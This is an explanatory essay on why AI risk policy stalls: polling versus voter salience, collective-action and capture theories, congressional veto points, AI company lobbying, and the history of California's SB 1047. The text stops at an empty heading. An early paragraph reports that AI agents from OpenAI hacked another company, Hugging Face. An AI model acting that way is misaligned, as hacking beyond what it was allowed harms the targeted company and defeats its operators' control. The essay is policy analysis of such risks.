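# Why AI risk policy is hard to change: industry interests, political incentives, media and technological momentum

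## What is AI risk policy, and why might a worried majority not get it?

AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People could misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Accidents could happen when a system that runs something important fails in a way its makers did not foresee. People could also lose control of AI systems, which would then act against their wishes without anyone being able to stop them. AI risk policy consists of public rules meant to reduce this risk. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies build.

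People disagree about how large the risk is. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging slower development, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports both statements, as well as the incident that prompted Congress to write bills over the summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. The hack was small compared with the events people fear, but it is the right kind of event to worry about.

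### The range of policies

Proposals to reduce AI risk run from mild to severe. In rough order of strictness:

1. Voluntary commitments. Companies promise to take certain precautions, and nobody can take them to court for breaking the promise.
2. Disclosure. The law makes companies publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents.
3. Liability. People who suffer harm can sue the company, often by showing that it failed in a "duty of care", the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.
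4. Testing before release. Government or independent evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it.
5. Licensing. A company needs the state's permission to train or sell a model, and the state can refuse.
6. A halt. The law forbids anyone to build systems above some level of ability, for a time or for good.

The order is only rough, since a liability rule with very large damages could hurt a company more than a testing rule with a lenient auditor.

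As of December 2026, the milder policies exist but most of the severe ones do not. On 29 September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord adds no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and California's requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Ordinary liability law covers AI companies, but Congress has added nothing specific to frontier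 models.

No US statute requires a licence to build or release an AI model. China comes closer, since it requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessment deals largely with political content. A halt to development has only been proposed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to ban "superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, falls between these extremes. It combines disclosure with outside audits and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

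### What Americans want, and what they vote on

This record is thin if judged only against the polls. In October 2026 a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About a week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

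A majority already held this view in August 2023, when a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of American voters wanted AI slowed down and 8% wanted it sped up, as Vox reported in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The wording and sample differ from those of the 2026 polls, so the drop from 72% to 64% isn't evidence that opinion changed. Despite three years of lopsided opinion, the United States has only a voluntary accord and a few state laws, with no federal statute on frontier safety.

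Part of the explanation is that the majority agrees on caution but on little else, so its support for caution does not amount to majority support for any particular bill. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans wanted development slowed, very few wanted it stopped, and most thought the country must develop AI faster than China. These wishes conflict, and polls seldom make people choose between them. People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Fox News, December 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, but 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee itself, 26% wanted the states to do it and 24% wanted Congress.

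The larger part of the explanation is salience, or how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians. Someone can firmly believe that AI is moving too fast and still vote on the price of petrol. Before the November elections, Pew Research Center asked registered voters about 16 issues (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Of these voters, 84% called the economy "very important" to their vote and 44% said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh, just below gun policy. AI was very important to 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republican ones. These figures probably overstate AI's importance to voters, because respondents could call all 16 issues very important.

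Karlyn Bowman, who has studied American opinion since the 1970s, explained a similar gap in Rowland (2026), *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*. She said everyone feels price rises at once, whereas government debt is abstract and people do not think about it from day to day. A future AI catastrophe is abstract in the same way. Pew found much stronger opinions about the data centres that run AI, which are tangible: 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres near them, including 43% who disliked them "a lot", while 8% liked them.

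A politician who votes against an AI safety bill loses little support from people who agree with the bill but will not remember the vote, and may please a donor who will remember it. Voters who do care have trouble knowing whom to reward, since about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The standard account of this problem comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. If a group wins something that every member will enjoy, each member does best by letting the others do the work. This free-rider problem matters less in a small group, where each member has a lot at stake and can see who is shirking, but it can stop a large group from acting at all. Political scientists often apply the idea to rules with concentrated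 costs and diffuse benefits, where a few companies pay and everyone else gains a little.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI firms $1 billion, and the reduction in risk would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The rule would cost $5 billion in total and provide $10 billion in benefits, leaving the country $5 billion better off.

Suppose a lobbying campaign against the rule costs $20 million. A single firm paying for all of it breaks even if the campaign raises the chance of killing the rule by 2 percentage points, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. If the five firms split the cost, each pays $4 million and breaks even at 0.4 percentage points. Five chief executives can agree to this in one phone call, and they will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

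A member of the public has 100 dollars at stake. If she gives 10 dollars to a campaign for the rule, the gift is worth it only if it raises the rule's chances by 10 percentage points, and no 10-dollar gift does that. If the rule passes, she gets her 100 dollars' worth of safety whether or not she gave. Just finding out what the bill contains might take her an evening. So she sensibly does nothing, and the other 99,999,999 people reason the same way. One dollar from each of them would raise 100 million dollars, five times what the firms need to spend, but no one has a reason to give first.

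Small donations remain hard to justify on financial grounds even if the 73% of people who worry about human survival value an AI rule at far more than 100 dollars. If the rule were worth 10,000 dollars to each person, a 10-dollar donation would still have to raise its odds of passing by a tenth of a percentage point to pay for itself, far more than one small donor can achieve. Olson's argument explains why the public starts at a disadvantage, but there are exceptions. People don't always calculate like this. They also join causes because they think it right, and a single rich donor can pay for a campaign alone, as Olson recognised. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in 1980 that laws with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits do pass when somebody works to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s.

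Olson's logic suggests that an industry will block rules it dislikes. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler added that industries often want rules. A state can limit who may enter a trade, fix prices or hold back substitute products, and the firms already in the trade will lobby for all of these. As a rule, he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then profits from it. This was later called regulatory capture, the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Stigler's evidence came from areas very different from software, such as occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights.

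Dickinson (2026) applies capture theory to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article that argues against most new technology laws. Regulators know less than the companies, so they ask the companies for advice. The companies then recommend their own practices as the standard, which smaller rivals will struggle to meet. This argument is awkward for a reader who wants stricter rules, because in capture theory laws that pass are as much a concern as laws that fail. An AI company might oppose a halt, tolerate audits and quietly favour a licence that only large firms can afford.

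### Many places to say no

Passing a law in the United States is hard, which helps lobbyists who want to stop one. A bill must get through committees in both chambers, a vote in the House, a Senate in which 41 of the 100 members can usually block it, and the president. Political scientists call the places where someone can stop a proposal veto points, and a bill's supporters must win at every one. If a bill faced five veto points and had an independent 70% chance at each, it would survive all five about 17% of the time.

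In the autumn of 2026, AI bills stalled at nearly every stage in Congress. A 269-page House discussion draft on AI covered so many subjects that up to eight committees could claim it, so it was split into 11 bills. The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up a bill that would require an emergency off-switch in advanced AI systems. A single objection can block such a request, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology first and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software (A News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Two weeks later, another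 Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Wider bipartisan talks, led by the Senate's Republican majority leader, had considered a duty of care, government auditors and a role for the courts in blocking unsafe models. Even if Congress agreed on a bill, it was unlikely to become law because Trump had suggested that he would not sign it (Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

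Bills can fail this way without corruption or even lobbying, since a senator with sincere doubts can stop a bill as effectively as one trying to please a donor. The procedure favors the status quo, whatever it is, and for frontier models in the United States the status quo is a near absence of federal rules.

### When the public is not looking

Industry does sometimes lose, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that this is more likely when the public is paying attention. He compared struggles over corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributed more to a lack of public attention than to campaign money. Voters did not follow the subject and the press seldom covered it, so politicians had little to gain by learning the details and deferred to the managers,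 who knew them. When an issue became prominent, the managers' expertise and contacts helped them much less because politicians had voters to please.

AI doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It drew wide public attention in September 2026, when company heads called for a slowdown and share prices fell on the news. But while millions of people have a view on whether AI should slow down, very few have one on which models a law should cover, who pays the auditor, or whether a federal rule should override state laws on the same matter (preemption). If Culpepper is right, companies should do best on questions like these, and also in the months after news coverage fades.

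### What happened when researchers counted

These theories are persuasive enough to be worth testing against large numbers of cases. The two studies discussed most often, both American, seem at first to disagree.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki, Kimball and Leech, 2009) followed 98 issues for about four years. The issues came from asking a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on most recently. For each issue, the study identified the sides and added up each side's money, members and connections. Policy did not change on most of the issues. The richer side won only a little more often than its opponents, not as often as one would expect if money bought policy. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), summarise the result as a modest tendency for outcomes to favour the side with more resources.

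The book's explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights. Wealthy interests won some of those long ago, so they now mostly need policy to stay the same. This makes the weak link between money and policy change less reassuring than it sounds. The study also sampled only issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it could not detect agenda-setting, which is influence over which questions are discussed at all.

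Gilens and Page looked more broadly at whose wishes predict what the government does. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile, using the higher earners as a stand-in for the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against each change, and checked whether it happened within four years.

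The preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when tested alone. When all three were in the same statistical model, the influence of average citizens fell almost to nothing (a coefficient of 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). With the other factors held at neutral, a change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% if four in five did. The chance was 16% when interest groups strongly opposed a change and 47% when they strongly favoured it. The paper notes that ordinary people still often get what they want, because they often want what the affluent want.

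Some journalists concluded from this famous finding that the United States was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, thinks the data cannot support so strong a claim. His main objection is that the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans are so alike (a correlation of 0.78 even after correction for survey error) that a regression has trouble separating their influence. He tested this by simulating data in which average citizens had a little over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of runs, the method still estimated average citizens' influence as practically zero.

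Bashir also found that when the middle and the affluent disagreed, each got its way about equally often. The full model explains only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes. Gilens replied in the same journal the following year, and the dispute over how much influence average citizens have remains open. I would not rely much on the figure of 0.03.

Despite their dispute, Gilens and Page and Bashir draw similar figures from the same data for how often popular changes happen. Gilens and Page report that when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. Bashir finds that when at least 80% of an income group favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time for people on middle incomes and 52% for the affluent. Even changes that both the affluent and interest groups strongly supported happened only about 56% of the time. So nearly everyone, including the affluent,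 fairly often fails to get the changes they want. If AI were a typical issue in this data, a safety standard with 86% support would have slightly worse than even odds of becoming policy within four years.

This evidence may not be typical, because the surveys ended in 2002 and pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, where Culpepper would expect the public to do best. Business groups have another advantage, since they are usually defending existing policy. Among the proposals on which any group took a position, most groups were opposed in 55% of cases and in favour in 36%.

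The two studies conflict less about money than they appear to. Baumgartner and his colleagues measured the resources on each side of 98 fights, while Gilens and Page counted the influential groups on each side of a much larger set of questions. It is quite possible that an extra million dollars changes little while a united industry changes a lot. Gilens and Page found that individual business groups were no more influential than mass-membership groups, but there were about twice as many business groups on each issue.

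### Resistance is not a verdict

Industry opposition to a rule shows what the rule would cost the firms, but very little about what it is worth to anyone else. Suppose the five firms in the invented example still lose 1 billion dollars each, but the rule is worth 10 dollars instead of 100 to each of the 100 million people. The rule now costs 5 billion dollars and is worth 1 billion, so it ought to fail. The firms will still hire the same lobbyists and run the same advertisements, because their own stake has not changed. Someone who fears AI would therefore be mistaken to treat their opposition as a sign that the rule would work.

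People also resist AI rules for reasons unrelated to profit. Paul's worry about an off-switch in prescription software raises a fair question about how such rules are drafted. Dickinson argues more generally that lawmakers cannot know enough about a technology that changes this fast to write good rules for it, and that bad rules are hard to repeal. He would leave most harms to the courts and the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract. That seems to me a reasonable answer for a defamatory chatbot, but a much weaker one for the large-scale harms that worry people most, since a lawsuit comes after the damage and needs a defendant who can pay for it. Still, his argument deserves a reply on its merits, not just a remark about who benefits from it.

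A rule's failure does not show that it was bad, because three forces could defeat even a worthwhile rule. The first is incentives, meaning what companies, politicians and rival states stand to gain or lose. These include structural power, the influence a business has even without lobbying because a government needs its investment. The second is the media, which do much to determine whether an issue gets public attention and for how long, though a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda) can change that within days. The third is technological momentum, the growing resistance of a technology to change as money, skills, organisations and habits build up around it. Momentum makes delay harmful in a way that a vote count does not capture, because a rule that fails this year may face a larger industry and more dependent users when it is proposed again.

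## How do AI companies press their case on governments?

Companies that could lose from AI rules can try to persuade the people who would write them. In the United States, some of these efforts are on record because lobbyists must file quarterly reports on their income or spending and the subjects they raised.

### What they spend

Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). The figure is rough. Firms don't have to split their fees by subject, so the total may include the whole fee from a client that paid for help with taxes, trade and AI. The search terms also included "robotics" and "smart glasses", but the total leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. Some of the money came from groups at odds with AI companies, such as the Recording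 Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyrights from AI developers and paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

A company's own filing gives one total for all its lobbying, with no separate figure for AI. For the third quarter of 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, and *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives the totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The subjects those three companies lobbied on come from *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026). Meta's subjects come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026), which covers the previous quarter.

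| Company | All federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Chip export controls, 6G networks, quantum computing, competition |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, AI rules in a children's safety bill, data centres' power costs |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Copyright, security tests of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust |

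The totals are not strictly comparable because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the two AI developers use the lobbying law's. Most of the growth is at the newer companies. Meta had already spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), while Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later (Munis, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, 2026).

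These are small sums for the companies. Nvidia spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025, roughly a millionth of its current value of about $6 trillion. Campaign contributions are larger. AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem that reported fees aren't broken down by issue. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI in 2025. Of the 100 organisations that hired the most of them, 91 were corporations or their trade groups (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). But in this count, a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who discussed nothing else.

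### How they get heard

Most lobbying never appears in filings, so researchers have had to ask people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. The interviewers asked which channels of influence mattered most and counted the interviews in which each came up. The counts therefore reflect the channels that informed outsiders had noticed, which may not be the ones that worked.

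Direct lobbying, which includes private meetings, briefings and dinners, came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. One interviewee said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because a refusal would look like a snub. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The company had an urgent reason to lobby because in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on it, which took its models offline. Another interviewee noted that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

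Companies also supply expertise that governments need and often lack, which helps the companies set the agenda. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for adding safeguards as its models grow more capable, and the White House collected voluntary commitments from several companies. One interviewee thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what the companies already do. Experts in nine interviews worried about information that companies withhold. For instance, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4, released in 2023, than it had about earlier models. Seven interviews covered officials' deference to celebrated technologists, and seven covered companies' influence over the press. Donations came up as an important channel at the time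 in only four.

AI companies sometimes hire people from government. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the French AI company Mistral as an adviser and shareholder. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The interviewees disagreed about whether such moves mattered much yet, but some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules.

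Funding of academic research came up in 10 interviews. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* how such funding can shape a field without corrupting anyone. Researchers honestly hold a range of views and use different methods. A company funds those whose work already suits it and doesn't interfere. They publish more, win promotion and train students, so their approach becomes more common. The results are well documented in medicine and nutrition. For example, reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely than other reviews to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

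The technology examples mostly concern social media. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing misinformation, which directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the platforms' design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the standards of proof in two studies. Meta's researchers, studying Facebook's benefits for well-being, accepted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. A collaboration on the 2020 election found that leaving the platform cut votes for Trump by 2.6%, and chance would produce such a result only 1.5% of the time. Because the collaborators had tested many effects, they applied a stricter correction and declared the result not significant. The correction is good practice, but it makes Meta's looser standard for favourable findings harder to defend.

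In AI the dependence is more basic, because few universities have the computing power to study large models without a company's help. Birhane, Angius and colleagues point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. Their paper appeared at one of these conferences, as did the paper by Wei and colleagues.

Companies also exert influence less visibly, through technical standards. Laws on technology often leave the details to technical bodies or codes of practice, and the people with the time and knowledge to take part tend to work for the companies. For example, industry took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and Birhane and colleagues cite an account of how successive drafts weakened human rights protections until they became optional. One expert whom Wei and colleagues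 interviewed suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies.

Companies can also put pressure on critics, especially their own employees. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. Such disputes have effects beyond the person involved, because a company's researchers are often the first to notice problems with its product, and they learn from what happens to their colleagues.

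### How much of this is capture?

Officials need to talk to an industry to regulate it well, so industry influence is not improper in itself. Wei and colleagues call it regulatory capture only if industry influence causes a policy to go against the public interest. By that standard, most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, though many disliked how much influence companies had. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation.

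Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed and call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on how they chose and read the articles. They collected 25 themselves, partly because the stories concerned capture, and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

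Two members of the team read each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen identical lists of mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then settled their disagreements together, dropping an instance if either still found the evidence too weak. Perfect agreement was unlikely with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but the lack of any overlap in about a third of the articles suggests that another team could have reached a quite different total. The method is also open to question because the team recorded "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative used to justify capture, and found it in 16 articles, yet some regulation does stifle innovation. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes, so their call to treat it as an emergency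 is based more on their judgement than on the count.

When a US agency writes a rule, it publishes a proposal or a request for information, and anyone may comment. The agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule. Legal scholars have worried about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they dominate the decision. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI.

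The study found that businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, comments from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Only private individuals cited fewer. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, who included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

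This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, at least in public comments. It does less to address the concerns of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, since nine interviews concerned companies that withhold information and only one concerned companies that supply too much. A company that withholds information would also cite little. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses but which Tran and colleagues classed separately, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may leave more heavily sourced arguments to their associations. The study also counted citations without assessing whether they were accurate or had any effect. Companies may also do their persuading outside written comments. Alexander Love, whose work Tran and colleagues cite, examined 854 federal rules and found that about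 two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

### Why a friendly rule proves little

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching an industry's wishes is not enough to prove capture. Officials may have wanted the same rule for their own reasons, voters may have wanted it, or the industry may have been right. To show capture, a critic needs evidence that the rule harms the public and that officials would have chosen differently without the industry's efforts.

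It is hard to tell how much lobbying changes AI policy. The Trump administration's decision to approve sales of advanced AI chips to China suited Nvidia, which makes the chips and had increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Lobbying may have influenced the decision, but some officials believed that selling the chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and they might have approved the sales anyway. People also disagree about whether the sales harm the United States. It is similarly unclear how much lobbying contributed to the administration's resistance to safety rules. President Trump calls catastrophic risk from AI a hoax, so he would probably oppose regulating it without being lobbied. Lobbying may still have helped form his view, but filings and citation counts can't show whether it did.

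### Do safety rules serve the leaders?

Some critics are more suspicious of companies that ask for regulation than of those that fight it, because, as Stigler argued, established firms often want rules. If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. The larger company might welcome the law for the burden it puts on smaller competitors, regardless of its effect on safety.

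A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which is close to Dickinson's argument. But only three of the 17 interviews covered companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had no profitable market to defend yet, an argument that is now out of date. The other said that a training run costing a billion dollars already keeps small companies out, so the cost of paperwork hardly matters. Many frontier laws also apply only to large developers, which removes much of the burden on start-ups. Most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all.

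The accusation can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some who make it, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. The firm invests in AI companies, and its spending on outside lobbyists more than tripled in 2025 to $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government. Because the motives of both camps are suspect, it is better to judge a rule by what it requires and of whom. A licence that only three companies could afford would deserve the suspicion, but a duty to report serious accidents, with an exemption for small developers, would be hard to use against a rival.

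On Stigler's view, companies talk about safety to bring in binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues nearly the reverse, that companies can use technical claims about AI safety to keep binding rules away and steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. For example, a company announces a safety framework, runs its own tests and publishes the results, and officials conclude that the risks are being handled. The federal record in the United States fits Yew and Judge better so far, since the companies' promises have produced the White House accord but no statute. Carpenter's caution also applies here, because Congress had many other reasons not to act, and a company can sincerely hold views on safety that are also convenient. Voluntary standards can also do some good while lawmakers argue, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

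### Companies on opposite sides

AI companies are divided over regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois, Munis reported. Under OpenAI's preferred bill, developers of frontier models would not be liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The bill Anthropic supported would require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

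Their federal lobbying also differs. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobby on export controls, but Anthropic has long called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more there. OpenAI has been lobbying on copyright and asking for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Without that protection, an agreement between rivals to warn each other about a dangerous flaw could look like a cartel. Lobbying filings list subjects but not positions, so two companies that list "AI safety oversight" may want opposite things.

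Much of the lobbying is for government help and has little to do with safety rules. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were seeking a supportive industrial policy as much as they were trying to deter regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). Gilens and Page's results suggest that industry groups do best when they take the same side. If so, AI companies should have more success with requests that no other large company opposes, such as faster approval for data centres, than on liability or chip exports, where there are leading AI companies on both sides.

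## What happened when US lawmakers tried to regulate AI risk?

Lobbying records show what companies spent but seldom what they got for it. The drafts of a bill are more informative, because anyone can compare the version the industry opposed with the version that became law. The comparison shows which duties survive opposition, though it can't prove regulatory capture. California and New York each revised a frontier AI safety bill after industry opposition. In Washington, the fight was over whether states should be free to pass such laws at all.

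### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision.

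Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. The strictest clause banned release if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill did not create a licensing system, because no official had to approve a release in advance.

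Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Some California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Nancy Pelosi criticised its likely effect on innovation, while Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). In a letter that CoinGeek quotes, Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

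Some of the criticism was false. Early drafts would have required developers to submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury, and some critics claimed that any mistake could send a developer to jail. Perjury means lying knowingly, so an honest mistake would not have counted. An article from Brookings, a think tank, describes the most extreme version of the claim, in which a state agency would jail people for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

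Wiener amended the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic. He removed the perjury clause and the planned Frontier Model Division, an agency to oversee the industry, but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developers, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous on safety but to give more legal certainty, since courts have interpreted "reasonable care" for centuries. Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill, though it still disliked letting the state set binding requirements for auditors (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California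 AI Regulation Legislation* (2024)).

The Assembly passed the bill 49–15, by JURIST's count, and the Senate passed it 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, for reasons that differed from the industry's. Most opponents thought the bill went too far, but Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

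Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law. But a size threshold has a practical advantage because a company knows before training starts whether the law will apply to it, while nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has built and tested it.

### The better objections

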